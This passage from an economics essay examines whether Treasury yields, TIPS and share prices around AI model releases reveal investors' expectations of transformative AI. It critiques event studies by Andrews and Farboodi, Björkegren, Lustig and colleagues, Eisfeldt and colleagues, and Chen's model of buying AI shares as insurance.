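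Andrews and Farboodi also rank the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and compare the two rankings. Over the 15-day window, the correlation is 0.50 for the 10-year Treasury and 0.61 for the 10-year TIPS, so yields tended to fall most when the forecast came forward most. The corrected p-value is 0.003. Over the 30-day window, the correlations drop to 0.15 and 0.22, and the p-value is 0.441.

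The 15-day correlations are the best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in yields. Bank failures and inflation reports also move yields, but it is hard to see why they would correlate with Metaculus forecasts. Still, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because some of the 30 releases were too close together to count as independent evidence. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, for example, came out one day apart in November 2025, so their windows contain almost the same yields and forecasts. Grouping releases that came within a week of the previous one leaves 23 episodes.

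It is also odd that yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. They looked at another Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The probability rose on average by 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases that brought the arrival date forward, and by 0.5 points around the 13 that pushed it back.

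This is plausible for the early releases but explains little about the later ones. By autumn 2023 the forecast probability was consistently above 95%, so it could hardly rise further. Almost all of the difference comes from 2022 and 2023, and only two of the 13 disappointing releases date from those years.

If nearly every release was good news, investors must also have repeatedly underestimated AI, because investors who forecast well should be disappointed about as often as they are pleasantly surprised. This is possible, since forecasters did underestimate AI's abilities throughout this period, but the fall in yields would then partly reflect investors' mistakes.

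The differences between maturities raise another doubt. Farboodi told MIT Sloan in 2025 that short-term yields had not changed much, which suggested that investors expected AI's effects to come years later. In the newer results, TIPS yields around the 17 good-news releases fall most at short maturities. Even the one-year Treasury yield falls, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.02 in the permutation test with the 15-day window. One-year yields depend mostly on what the Federal Reserve will do in the next few months, which has little to do with transformative AI.

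### Comparing Treasuries with TIPS

To test whether a smaller chance of extinction or complete abundance could explain the whole fall in yields, Andrews and Farboodi divide the price of an ordinary Treasury by the price of a TIPS that pays on the same date. For bonds that make a single payment in *h* years, the ratio is

$$\frac{V_{\text{Treasury}}}{V_{\text{TIPS}}} = \left(\frac{1+y_{\text{Treasury}}}{1+y_{\text{TIPS}}}\right)^{-h}$$

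Like the ratio of share price to bond price in the earlier example, this ratio does not change when investors revise only their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome.

If the 20-year Treasury yields 5% and the 20-year TIPS yields 3%, the ratio is 0.681. If the yearly chance of extinction then falls by a tenth of a percentage point, both yields fall by about ten basis points and the ratio stays at 0.681. If investors instead expect lower inflation, and only the Treasury yield falls by ten basis points, the ratio rises to 0.694.

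Around the model releases, the ratio hardly changed for short maturities but rose for long ones. The rise was marginally significant for nine-year bonds and clearer at longer maturities. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that a lower chance of an extreme outcome cannot be the only reason yields fell, and that investors probably also expected lower inflation in the long run.

The test does not rule out that investors lowered both their inflation forecasts and their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome. The first change would explain the ratio, and the second would explain why TIPS yields also fell, which lower expected inflation does not explain.

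### What the fall would mean for growth and extinction

To estimate how much investors changed their minds, Andrews and Farboodi use a model in which a single household stands for everyone. They look at the real interest rates that TIPS prices imply for lending that begins ten years from now, because AI's effect on growth may take time to appear. Leaving out influences unrelated to AI, the model says that the rate for lending over the *n* years after that is roughly

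$$f_n \approx \rho + \delta + \sigma g - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, n\, s^2$$

As in the Ramsey rule, *ρ* is impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, *g* is expected consumption growth, and *σ* is the wish to smooth consumption. The new term contains *s*, which measures how unsure investors are about the growth rate. If growth is lower than expected, the shortfall compounds every year, so uncertainty matters more the longer the loan lasts. Greater uncertainty would lower the rate on a ten-year loan by ten times as much as the rate on a one-year loan.

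Rates fell by 0.098 percentage points per release compared with other dates. The fall was about the same at every maturity, so greater uncertainty about growth does not seem to be the cause. If investors changed only their view of extreme outcomes, the yearly chance they assign to those outcomes fell by the same amount. If they changed only their view of growth, and *σ* is 2, expected consumption growth fell by half as much, or 0.049 points a year.

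Each of these changes is small, but the totals over 30 releases are hard to believe. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points. If investors had begun with the 1.8% a year that Chow and colleagues assumed for an economy without transformative AI, they would have ended with about 0.3%. They would then have expected people to become 10% richer over thirty years instead of 70%. Hardly anyone became that pessimistic about growth between 2022 and 2025.

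The other reading is even stranger. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome could fall by 2.93 points only if it started at 2.93% or higher. A yearly chance of 2.93% implies a 59% probability of extinction or complete abundance within thirty years. Investors would have had to believe this in November 2022, when few of them had thought about AI at all, and then lose nearly all of that belief as AI improved.

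Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the estimates are surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible. The most likely problem is that ten basis points overstates the typical effect. When the data are this noisy, only large estimates are statistically significant, so significant estimates tend to be too large. A true effect of two or three basis points per release would require much smaller changes in investors' beliefs.

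Share prices provide little evidence that investors became pessimistic. Andrews and Farboodi ran the same regression on the S&P 500 and on Nvidia's shares and found that, apart from brief periods early in the window, both moved much as they did around random dates. If investors had concluded that people would be much poorer in future, they would presumably have expected lower company profits too, though lower interest rates could have offset the effect on share prices by making future profits more valuable. The test is also weak, at least for Nvidia. If its shares move by about 3% on an ordinary day, they typically move by 23% over 60 trading days, and even an average of 30 separate windows would typically be off by 4%.

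### The gloomier version of 2025

The first version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, had half as many dates and a more striking conclusion.

| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | 15, in 2023 and 2024 | 30, from November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Developers | Five, including DeepSeek | Four, without DeepSeek |
| Main window | 15 trading days on either side | 30 trading days on either side |
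| Method | Simple average | Regression that allows for overlap |
| Fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, per release | 0.132 points | 0.098 points |
| Conclusion | Releases may have "fueled pessimism" about AI and growth | Investors may take transformative AI seriously |

Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought growth expectations would rise, if anything, and found the fall in yields "very, very surprising". The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper still gave only two explanations for the fall, lower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. By July 2026 they had added several models in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth, including those of Maresca and Caballero. The 2025 version's pessimism came more from its model than from the data, so they were right to drop it.

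It is also uncertain whether investors take transformative AI seriously. If the releases really lowered yields, investors must think AI will affect more than the profits of a few technology companies. But they could still expect it to add only a few tenths of a percentage point to growth.

In the first version, Andrews and Farboodi also found that yield movements around releases were no larger than usual, only more likely to be downward. This fits poorly with the idea that releases bring important news, which should make yields move more than usual in one direction or the other.

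However, the fall in yields also appears in new data. Sixteen of the 30 dates in the newer version of the paper come from 2025, which the first version's main sample did not include. When Andrews and Farboodi analyse 2025 separately, yields again fall around the releases that brought the forecast forward, although the estimate is imprecise because there are so few dates.

### Open and closed models

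Nearly all the models in these samples are closed, meaning their developers keep the trained model private and sell access to it. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run it. Björkegren added these open-weight models and found that yields rise around their releases.

Björkegren's sample has 47 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The open ones come mainly from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google. The table shows how far yields on 30-year bonds had moved 10 to 15 trading days after a release. It gives ranges because the estimate varies from day to day.

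| Bond | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury | Down 13–18 basis points | Up 11–15 | 27–30 |
| TIPS | Down 7–10 | Up 7–9 | 15–18 |

When Björkegren pools all 47 models, the two effects cancel and yields hardly change. That would resolve the problem of the implausible totals, because investors need not have changed their minds much overall. The fall around closed models and the gap between the two groups hold up in most robustness checks. The rise around open models is less certain, because in some checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

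Open and closed models use much the same technology, so AI progress in general does not easily explain this result. Björkegren suggests that it may matter who receives the gains. If investors think closed models will enrich a few companies while open models will benefit everyone, the result would fit economic models in which the safe rate falls when growth goes mainly to shareholders. Open models might also lead more companies to borrow to build their own AI systems, which would push yields up.

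I would not put much weight on either explanation yet, because the regression has to separate releases that happened at almost the same time. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025 and a closed one, GPT-5, two days later. The windows cover 15 trading days on either side of each release, so these two share 29 of their 31 days, and the regression has to attribute both a rise and a fall in yields to nearly the same six weeks. The gap between open and closed models also appears suspiciously early. For 30-year Treasuries, nearly a third of it is present ten trading days before the release, when few investors could have known what the model would be able to do.

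The two studies also disagree about whether the change in yields depends on the forecasts. Björkegren finds no meaningful difference in yields between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back. After adding 14 open-weight releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, Andrews and Farboodi still found that yields fell around releases that brought the date forward, though the result was less significant. The samples differ in their dates and developers, but a strong effect should not depend so much on which models are included.

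### Whether AI makes US government debt safer

The explanations so far have treated Treasuries as safe. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (April 2026), the economist Hanno Lustig and his coauthors Kung and Paron argued that yields fall on good AI news because faster growth makes the government more likely to pay its debts in full.

The argument is that growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. According to the Congressional Budget Office, if annual productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower than expected over the next decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets, while Medicare's cost depends mostly on how many people turn 65, and pensions already being paid rise with prices rather than wages.

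Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would lower yields on US government debt by about 70 basis points and raise the debt's market value by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. An extra half a percentage point would raise its value by $6.5 trillion, and the debt would reach about 124% of GDP by 2055 instead of 172%.

Lustig, Kung and Paron measure a fall of 9 basis points in the 10-year yield over fifteen days around 17 releases. If a 0.1-point rise in expected annual growth lowers the yield by 70 basis points, each release raised expected growth by 0.013 points. The total for all 17 is about 0.2 points, which is far easier to believe than a fall of 1.47 points.

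But 70 basis points seems much too high. The payments on a Treasury bond do not grow with the economy, so better public finances can lower yields only by reducing the extra yield that investors demand for the risk of default or inflation. By the same conversion, half a point of extra growth would lower yields by about 3.5 percentage points, which is surely more than all of that extra yield. The paper is also inconsistent, giving the effect of 0.1 points of growth as 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another.

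Congress might also spend the windfall. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. And because the federal government relies heavily on taxing wages, revenue could grow more slowly than the economy if AI replaced workers.

Andrews and Farboodi use credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, to test whether Treasury yields fell because investors came to see the US government as safer. If so, insuring its debt should have become cheaper. But the price of five-year insurance mostly moved as it did around random dates, even though five-year Treasury yields fell. Andrews and Farboodi also look at the gap between corporate and Treasury yields, which should have widened around good AI news if the government alone had become safer. The gap narrowed slightly around good news and widened around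 disappointing releases.

This is decent evidence against the idea that investors became less worried about default. It is weaker evidence against the broader argument about public finances. A government that borrows in its own currency can also let inflation reduce the value of its debt, and credit default swaps do not pay out for that. If investors became less worried about such inflation, they would accept lower yields on ordinary Treasuries without changing what they paid for the swaps. But this would not explain why yields on TIPS fell, since TIPS protect their owners from inflation.

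### Other news on the same dates

All these explanations assume that AI caused the movements, but a few large events unrelated to AI could account for much of them. The 10-year Treasury yield fell by more than a percentage point between late October and late December 2023, as inflation slowed and the Federal Reserve signalled that it would cut interest rates. Grok 1, Claude 2.1 and the first Gemini all came out in those two months. If the window around each release included half a percentage point of that fall, these three releases alone would lower the simple average over 30 dates by five basis points, about half of the average decline. The regression counts each day only once, but its estimate still includes the fall as an effect of the releases.

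The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a similar case. The bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4 and Claude came out, and investors rushed into government bonds. The collapse also falls within the 30-day window around the release of Google's Bard on 6 February, so leaving out the March releases does not entirely remove its effect.

Andrews and Farboodi test whether a few dates drive the result by repeating the analysis without each possible set of one, two or three dates. Yields still fall around the releases that brought the forecast forward, but the fall is no longer significant when some sets of two or three dates are left out. This suggests that no single event explains the fall, but two or three together may be responsible for its apparent strength. Andrews and Farboodi also control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and compare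 the releases with Fed meetings, technology conferences, inflation reports and Treasury auctions. The fall remains significant for long maturities in these checks.

Choosing the dates also requires some judgement. The first version's dates end in 2024, partly to avoid the tariffs and other policy changes of 2025, while the newer version includes two releases within two weeks of the tariff announcement of 2 April 2025. The two versions also date some models differently. The date for Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March 2024 to 15 May, and the date for OpenAI's o1 moved from the full release in December to the preview in September. Each choice is defensible, and there is no sign that Andrews and Farboodi made them to get a particular result, but with so few dates, such choices can affect the p-values.

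If news of a model leaks weeks before its release, an event window that starts too late will miss part of investors' reaction and understate the effect. A fall in yields that begins before the release could therefore be a response to AI or to unrelated news, and researchers cannot tell which from an event study unless someone recorded when the information got out.

Long-term yields rose in 2026, after the sample ended. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributed part of the rise to the bonds companies were selling to pay for data centres. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) was more doubtful, because those bonds were becoming weaker substitutes for Treasuries. Either way, the rise does not contradict the event study, because model releases are only one way AI can affect bond yields.

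New releases offer a cleaner test because researchers can fix the list of developers, the windows and the method in advance. But at the 2025 rate of 16 release dates a year, chance alone would typically shift the average change in the 10-year yield over the 15-day window by about 8 basis points. A year of new releases could therefore show no fall even if the effect is real.

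## What share prices reveal about AI expectations, and what they hide

The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no more than usual around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, even though bond yields fell. AI raises a share index in some ways and lowers it in others, so the net effect can be close to zero even when each separate effect is large. The lack of unusual moves therefore doesn't show that shareholders ignore AI.

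### Faster growth and the price of an index

Suppose the companies in an index will pay a total dividend *D* next year, and that dividends then grow at a rate *g* forever. If investors discount future payments at a rate *r*, the index is worth

$$P = \frac{D}{1+r} + \frac{D(1+g)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{D(1+g)^2}{(1+r)^3} + \dots = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

so the price-dividend ratio is

$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{r-g}$$

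At a discount rate of 5%, raising expected growth from 2% to 3% raises the ratio from 33 to 50. This is presumably what people have in mind when they read high share prices as a forecast of rapid growth. But it holds the discount rate fixed, and by the Ramsey rule the discount rate is *ρ* + *σg*, which also rises with growth. Substituting gives

$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{\rho + (\sigma - 1)g}$$

Growth raises the ratio if *σ*, which measures the wish to smooth consumption, is below 1, and lowers it if *σ* is above 1. The table assumes impatience of 1%.

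| Growth forever | Ratio if *σ* = 0.95 | Ratio if *σ* = 1 | Ratio if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 111 | 100 | 33 |
| 4% | 125 | 100 | 20 |
| 10% | 200 | 100 | 9 |
| 30% | No finite price | 100 | 3 |

If *σ* is 2, investors who suddenly came to expect growth of 10% instead of 2% would cut the price of the index by nearly three quarters, although every company in it was about to become far more profitable. Even if growth returned to 2% after twenty years at 10%, the ratio would still fall to about 13. If *σ* is 1, the ratio is 100 whatever growth investors expect, so the actual ratio of about 94 in May 2026 would be equally compatible with stagnation and explosive growth.

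The formula leaves out risk and assumes that dividends grow as fast as consumption, so it is unsuitable for valuing real shares. But it does show why the level of an index is such a poor guide to growth. In an appendix to their 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite the economist John Cochrane's view that growth lowers share prices in the case that best fits the data. The appendix gives the condition for this as 1/*σ*, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, being greater than one, but it should be less than one.

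### From AI's gains to shareholders' profits

Shareholders in an index receive only part of the value AI produces. Suppose AI creates $5 trillion of value a year. If competition between developers passes 80% of it to customers, unlisted companies earn half of the rest, and governments tax what remains at 30%, shareholders in listed companies get $350 billion, or 7% of the total. That share depends heavily on each of these assumptions, none of which has much to do with when transformative AI will arrive. Shareholders would get nothing if a government seized the companies or if humanity went extinct.

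Private companies became less of a problem when Anthropic listed in November 2026, but OpenAI was still private. In early 2023, investors who wanted a stake in OpenAI had to buy Microsoft shares. One reader of the appendix applied the usual ratio of market value to yearly revenue to the $105 billion that Microsoft might receive from its planned investment in OpenAI, and estimated that the investment could raise Microsoft's value by $1 trillion, or about 60%. Another reader pointed out that the $105 billion would arrive over many years. Spread over ten years, it would be worth only about 6% of Microsoft's value by the same method. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1% when it announced the deal, an ordinary daily move, perhaps because most investors already expected it.

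Chow and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that trying to extract AI expectations from share prices is "simply futile". One critic replied that if investors expect an AI boom, chip makers' shares should rise relative to shares in general, since these companies are mostly public and hard for newcomers to displace. On LessWrong, a reader of Chow and colleagues likewise suggested comparing AI shares with other shares to remove the effect of the discount rate.

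Comparing companies' share prices helps, but it removes the effect of the discount rate completely only if the companies earn their profits at the same time. If the discount rate rises from 3% to 6%, a company that will pay its shareholders in 5 years loses 13% of its value, while one that will pay them in 20 years loses 44%. An AI company with distant profits could therefore fall relative to a supermarket chain because investors expect faster growth, which raises the discount rate. It is better to compare companies that differ in their exposure to AI but are otherwise similar, and the release of ChatGPT gave economists a chance to do this.

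### Companies whose work ChatGPT could do

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) asked whether investors valued companies differently once ChatGPT showed what language models could do for their employees. They took 19,265 tasks, which make up 923 occupations, from a government database and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT, or tools built on it, would let a worker do each task at the same quality in at most half the time. They used these judgments to calculate each occupation's exposure, and millions of public employee profiles to work out which occupations each company employed. Average exposure was 40% for white-collar occupations and 9% for blue-collar and service occupations.

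Eisfeldt and colleagues then sorted companies into five groups by exposure. From 30 November to 14 December 2022, the most exposed group returned 0.44 percentage points a day more than the least exposed. The latest revision of their paper puts the total gap over those two weeks at about 5%, and the first version puts it at over 9% by the end of March 2023. The gap had not been growing before ChatGPT's release, and it did not close afterwards. In a talk at the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), Schubert pointed to a second rise when GPT-4 came out.

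Eisfeldt and colleagues still find the gap when they compare companies within the same industry and when they leave out the technology sector, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because exposed companies are technology companies. The gap is also larger for companies with more data of their own, which makes sense if AI needs data to be useful.

Interest rates are a more serious problem. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled smaller rate rises, and technology shares jumped. Companies with many office workers may respond to such news much as technology companies do. Adjusting for company size, valuation, profitability and investment reduces the daily gap from 0.44 to 0.35 points, according to Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values*, an asset manager's summary. That adjustment may not remove the whole effect of interest rates, and there was only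 one ChatGPT release to study. The second rise is no easier to attribute to AI, because it followed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

Changes in job postings and wages make the AI explanation more convincing. After the release, occupations that were one standard deviation more exposed (a moderately large difference) had 8% fewer job postings and 0.6% lower hourly wages. Both effects were stronger where ChatGPT could do an occupation's core tasks, such as a proofreader's corrections, rather than side tasks such as taking notes. Investors seem to have expected companies to save on labour. However, Schubert said in his talk that most research has so far found relatively small effects on employment.

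A gain of 5% also implies modest expectations. Take a company with $50 million in wages and $10 million in profit. Its shares should rise 5% if investors expect an extra $500,000 of profit a year, which is 1% of the wage bill. If ChatGPT halved the time its staff spent on 40% of their tasks, the company could in principle save 20% of its wages and double its profit. Investors apparently expected shareholders to keep about a twentieth of those savings. The share prices are consistent with investors doubting the technology, expecting companies to adopt it slowly, or expecting competition to pass the savings on to customers.

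### The DeepSeek sell-off

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. The Nasdaq Composite fell about 3%. A week earlier, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on many tests. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of R1's base model cost less than $6 million.

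If a small budget could buy that much ability, transformative AI was probably closer. Investors seem to have sold Nvidia that day because developers might need fewer chips and American companies might find it harder to charge high prices for their models, not because AI had turned out to be less capable than they thought. Other share prices fit this reading. Vistra and Constellation, which sell electricity to data centres, fell by more than 20%, while Apple and the software company Salesforce, which stood to gain from cheaper AI, rose by 3% to 4%.

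The timing suggests that markets don't always absorb technical news immediately. DeepSeek had published the cost figure in December, and anyone could download R1 from 20 January. Share prices didn't move until a week later, after the story had spread and DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's download chart. Nvidia then rose nearly 9% on the Tuesday, about half its earlier percentage loss. An event study with a window of a day or two around the release would have missed both the fall and the recovery.

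### When AI became a threat to other companies

A year later investors began selling the shares of companies that AI might replace. Robeco described the change in February 2026 as a shift from worrying that AI was overhyped to fearing that it could automate large parts of the economy. Shares in data providers, financial firms, property brokers and freight companies all fell sharply.

| Date in 2026 | News | Approximate falls that day |
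|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Anthropic releases tools for legal and other office work | Thomson Reuters 16%, RELX 14%, a basket of US software shares 6% |
| 10 February | A start-up launches an AI tool for tax planning | Raymond James 9%, Charles Schwab 7% |
| 11 February | No single announcement | CBRE and Jones Lang LaSalle, property brokers, 12% each |
| 12 February | A tiny company promotes its AI freight software | C.H. Robinson, a freight broker, 15% |
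| 23 February | The Citrini essay spreads; Anthropic describes how Claude can update old business software | IBM 13%, American Express 7% |

The freight software came from a company that used to make karaoke machines. The company's announcement is unlikely to have contained much information about what AI would be able to do, so investors were probably reacting to a possibility they had not considered, or to each other.

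Citrini's essay, the fictional memo from 2028, had a larger audience, but other news came out around the same time. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% on the Monday after the essay appeared. President Trump had announced higher tariffs over the same weekend, and IBM faced separate bad news from Anthropic. The interviewer in the Mercatus Center podcast said only that markets "allegedly" responded to the essay. The fall in American Express shares is better evidence of the essay's influence than the fall in the index, because the essay had named the company among the losers.

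Halperin doubted the essay's forecast of collapsing demand, because the money companies earn from sales becomes somebody's income, and that person has to spend or invest it. The economist Alex Imas tried to reproduce the collapse in several formal models and found that it needed extreme assumptions. This is a good objection to the forecast of a general slump, but shareholders in a card company or a software firm can still lose money if customers leave, even when the economy is growing well.

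We can learn more about expected capabilities from these falls than from the DeepSeek episode. A seller of legal databases has no stake in which laboratory wins or how many chips it needs, so investors must have thought AI had become more likely to take over some of the seller's business. They need not have expected this to happen soon or completely. Suppose investors discount a company's profits at 8% and expect them to grow by 5% a year forever. By the first formula above, lowering expected growth to 4.5% reduces the share price by 14%, about as much as RELX fell.

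IBM's fall also complicates the evidence from 2022. In the first version of their study, Eisfeldt and colleagues ranked IBM as the most exposed to AI of the largest American companies, and exposed companies gained when ChatGPT came out. By 2026 exposure looked more like a threat. A company saves money if AI can do half of its employees' work, but customers may not need the company if AI can do nearly all of it. There were already hints of this in the first version, where more exposed property companies did worse than less exposed ones after the release, and finance as a whole lost value.

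The same belief about AI can raise a company's share price at one level of AI ability and lower it at another. To interpret a fall in the price, an observer has to know which level investors think AI has reached.

### The day after AGI arrived

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made his claim about Astra and AGI on Sunday 6 September 2026, and American exchanges were closed the next day for a holiday. On Tuesday Nvidia fell 2%, SoftBank rose 2% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose 15%. When Huang had made a similar claim on a podcast in March, Nvidia fell 0.3%. Roytburg concluded that investors either did not believe Huang or had already priced AGI in.

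Nvidia's share price cannot show whether investors disbelieved Huang's statement that AGI had arrived or already agreed with it. Suppose AGI would raise the company's value by half. If his statement moved investors' probability that AGI had arrived from 5% to 6%, the share price should rise by about 0.5%, and if it moved them from 95% to 96%, by about 0.3%. These movements are too similar to tell apart in the price of a share that often moves by 3% on an ordinary day.

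CoreWeave's rise is less likely to be noise, but it probably had little to do with the word AGI. D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria pointed out that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI ahead of its rivals for the first time in about a year. Doubts about its debt had depressed CoreWeave's shares for months. A better model from an important customer makes that debt safer even if nobody changes their view of transformative AI.

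Luria also described Nvidia as the share traders sell to raise money to buy something like CoreWeave. On that account, Nvidia fell because investors were optimistic about AI, although the fall looks like a sign of pessimism.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a falling market

The news in November 2026 was more impressive, and the market's reaction was more confusing. On the morning of Thursday 19 November, Associated Press' *Wall Street rallies toward its first gain in 6 days* (2026) credited Anthropic's share sale with reviving AI shares. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails to revive AI* (2026) reported that the rally was over by the afternoon. By then, traders saw a 94% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December.

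On Friday the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, the Nasdaq Composite 5.3% and Anthropic 9.1%. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) attributed the selling to doubts about AI companies' spending and market values, and to midterm victories for candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction. On the same day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

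Some people connected the two. In a LessWrong post, *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?*, Pretentious Penguin (2026) wondered whether superintelligence might be within reach but investors unwilling to pay for the computing power. That could happen, but Friday's prices are not evidence for it, because investors who sold that day did not know about the proof. It came out just after the market closed, according to Marcus (2026) in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*.

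The following week provides a slightly better test. By Tuesday Anthropic's shares had touched $76, below the $83 at which the company had sold them. *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) quoted one analyst who feared a slowdown in data-centre construction and another who thought the shares had simply been too expensive. By the morning of 2 December the price had recovered to $112.71, 48% above the low, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). These movements are weak evidence of how investors judged the proof, since investors would seem indifferent if the record ended on Tuesday and thrilled if it ended eight days later. Anthropic had also traded for only two days when the proof appeared, so nobody knew what a normal movement in its shares was, and part of the later buying came from index funds.

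The proof is easier to interpret than Huang's statement in one respect, because investors are unlikely to have priced in this particular result. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Investors could still have expected AI to become extremely good at mathematics in general, or have thought that mathematics matters little for profits. Marcus argued that the proof did not amount to AGI, since Alpöge had guided the work for months. Many investors may have agreed, or may have been too busy with interest rates and data centres to form a view. Finding out would require comparing price movements after many such results with those on ordinary days, because daily movements of 5% to 10% would hide a lasting 5% gain from one proof.

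### Buying AI shares out of fear

People might also buy AI shares as insurance, whereas everything so far assumes that they buy them because they expect large profits. A software engineer who expects AI to take her job may want to own shares in the companies building it, even at a price so high that she expects a poor return. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, works out how this would affect share prices in *Hedging the Singularity*.

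The model has two kinds of shares and a typical household whose preferences set their prices. Each year there is a small chance of an "AI singularity", a sudden leap in what AI can produce. If it happens:

1. Total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, mainly because AI displaces its labour. The household ends up consuming 75% of what it did before.
2. The household is strongly averse to risk (its *σ* is 4), so it values an extra unit of consumption about 3.2 times as much as before.
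3. AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%. Since total dividends also rise by half, AI dividends become 3.2 times as large. Other companies' dividends rise by only 20%.
4. A claim on AI dividends is therefore worth about ten times as much to the household as it would have been without the singularity, compared with under four times for other shares.

Households cannot fully insure themselves because founders and early investors hold much of the valuable equity, and some of the companies that will profit do not exist yet. Public AI shares are the only partial insurance available, so households bid up the price of these shares.

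The table shows some of the resulting price-dividend ratios.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares | AI ratio divided by the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

To see how much of the premium comes from fear, suppose the household keeps its full share of consumption and everything else stays the same. AI dividends still more than triple in a singularity, but the household is now 50% richer when it receives them and has little use for more. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, the ratios therefore drop to about 9.1 for AI shares and 8.8 for others, and nearly all of the premium disappears. Both ratios are slightly below the 9.5 they would be with no chance of a singularity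 because, as explained at the start, good news about growth lowers share prices when *σ* is above 1.

Extinction risk shrinks the premium because insurance is useful only to survivors. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the household collects on its AI shares in only four fifths of them. If every singularity did, both kinds of shares would trade at about 8.6 times dividends and there would be no premium. Investors who are equally frightened of AI could therefore push AI share prices up if they fear poverty, or down if they fear death.

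The size of the premium is much less certain than its direction. For AI shares in the third row, a shortcut formula in the paper that ignores how the ratio changes after the first singularity gives a ratio of 76 instead of 26.5. The table's ratios are also far below the S&P 500's actual 94, so only the comparison between the two kinds of shares is meaningful. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, and Chen warns in a preface that one of its propositions, about whether households would want to block AI development, is wrong as stated. The pricing results do not depend on that proposition.

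The choice of household matters more. Rich families and large funds own most shares, and many of them live on capital instead of wages. If they set the price of Nvidia, fear of losing a salary should have little effect on it. But they may have other reasons to pay extra. A reader of the 2023 appendix argued that donors who care about the long-term future should want more AI shares than other investors, because their money will be most useful if AI turns out to be important. These donors would also have a reason to buy AI shares even if they didn't think the shares were cheap.

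### Telling fear from optimism

The most direct test of Chen's model would be whether, among people with the same forecast of AI profits, those whose jobs are most at risk from AI own more AI shares. A researcher would have to ask investors for their forecasts, because programmers are both exposed to AI and more likely than most people to be enthusiastic about it.

If investors hold AI shares as insurance against a singularity, they should accept a lower average return on them. With the numbers in the third row, AI shares return about 5.8% in a year without a singularity, and other shares return 9.7%. Actual AI shares have done far better than others since 2022, but the model could still be right if investors became more worried about a singularity over that time. If they raised their estimate of its yearly chance from 0.1% to 1%, the price of AI shares would have risen by about 155% relative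 to dividends, compared with 36% for other shares. Only a much longer record could show whether AI shares return less on average.

Government policy could show more quickly whether investors buy AI shares for profit or as insurance. In the model, a tax on the private owners of AI that supports displaced households makes AI shares less valuable, because households need less insurance. If investors cared only about profits, a credible promise of such support should not change AI share prices, as long as listed companies did not have to pay for it. In practice they would probably have to pay some of it, so a researcher would need to find a policy that helped workers but was funded by someone else.

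Each large listing should also shrink the premium, since it lets ordinary investors buy equity that only insiders could hold before. AI shares did fall the day after Anthropic's debut, but investors may have sold other AI shares to buy Anthropic's, and the doubts about data centres had been spreading for weeks.

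## How markets treat catastrophic risk

Households in Chen's model foresee a possible disaster and buy AI shares as insurance against it. When real disasters approached in 1914 and 2020, investors marked down the most directly exposed assets but left the rest of the market alone until very late.

### The summer of 1914

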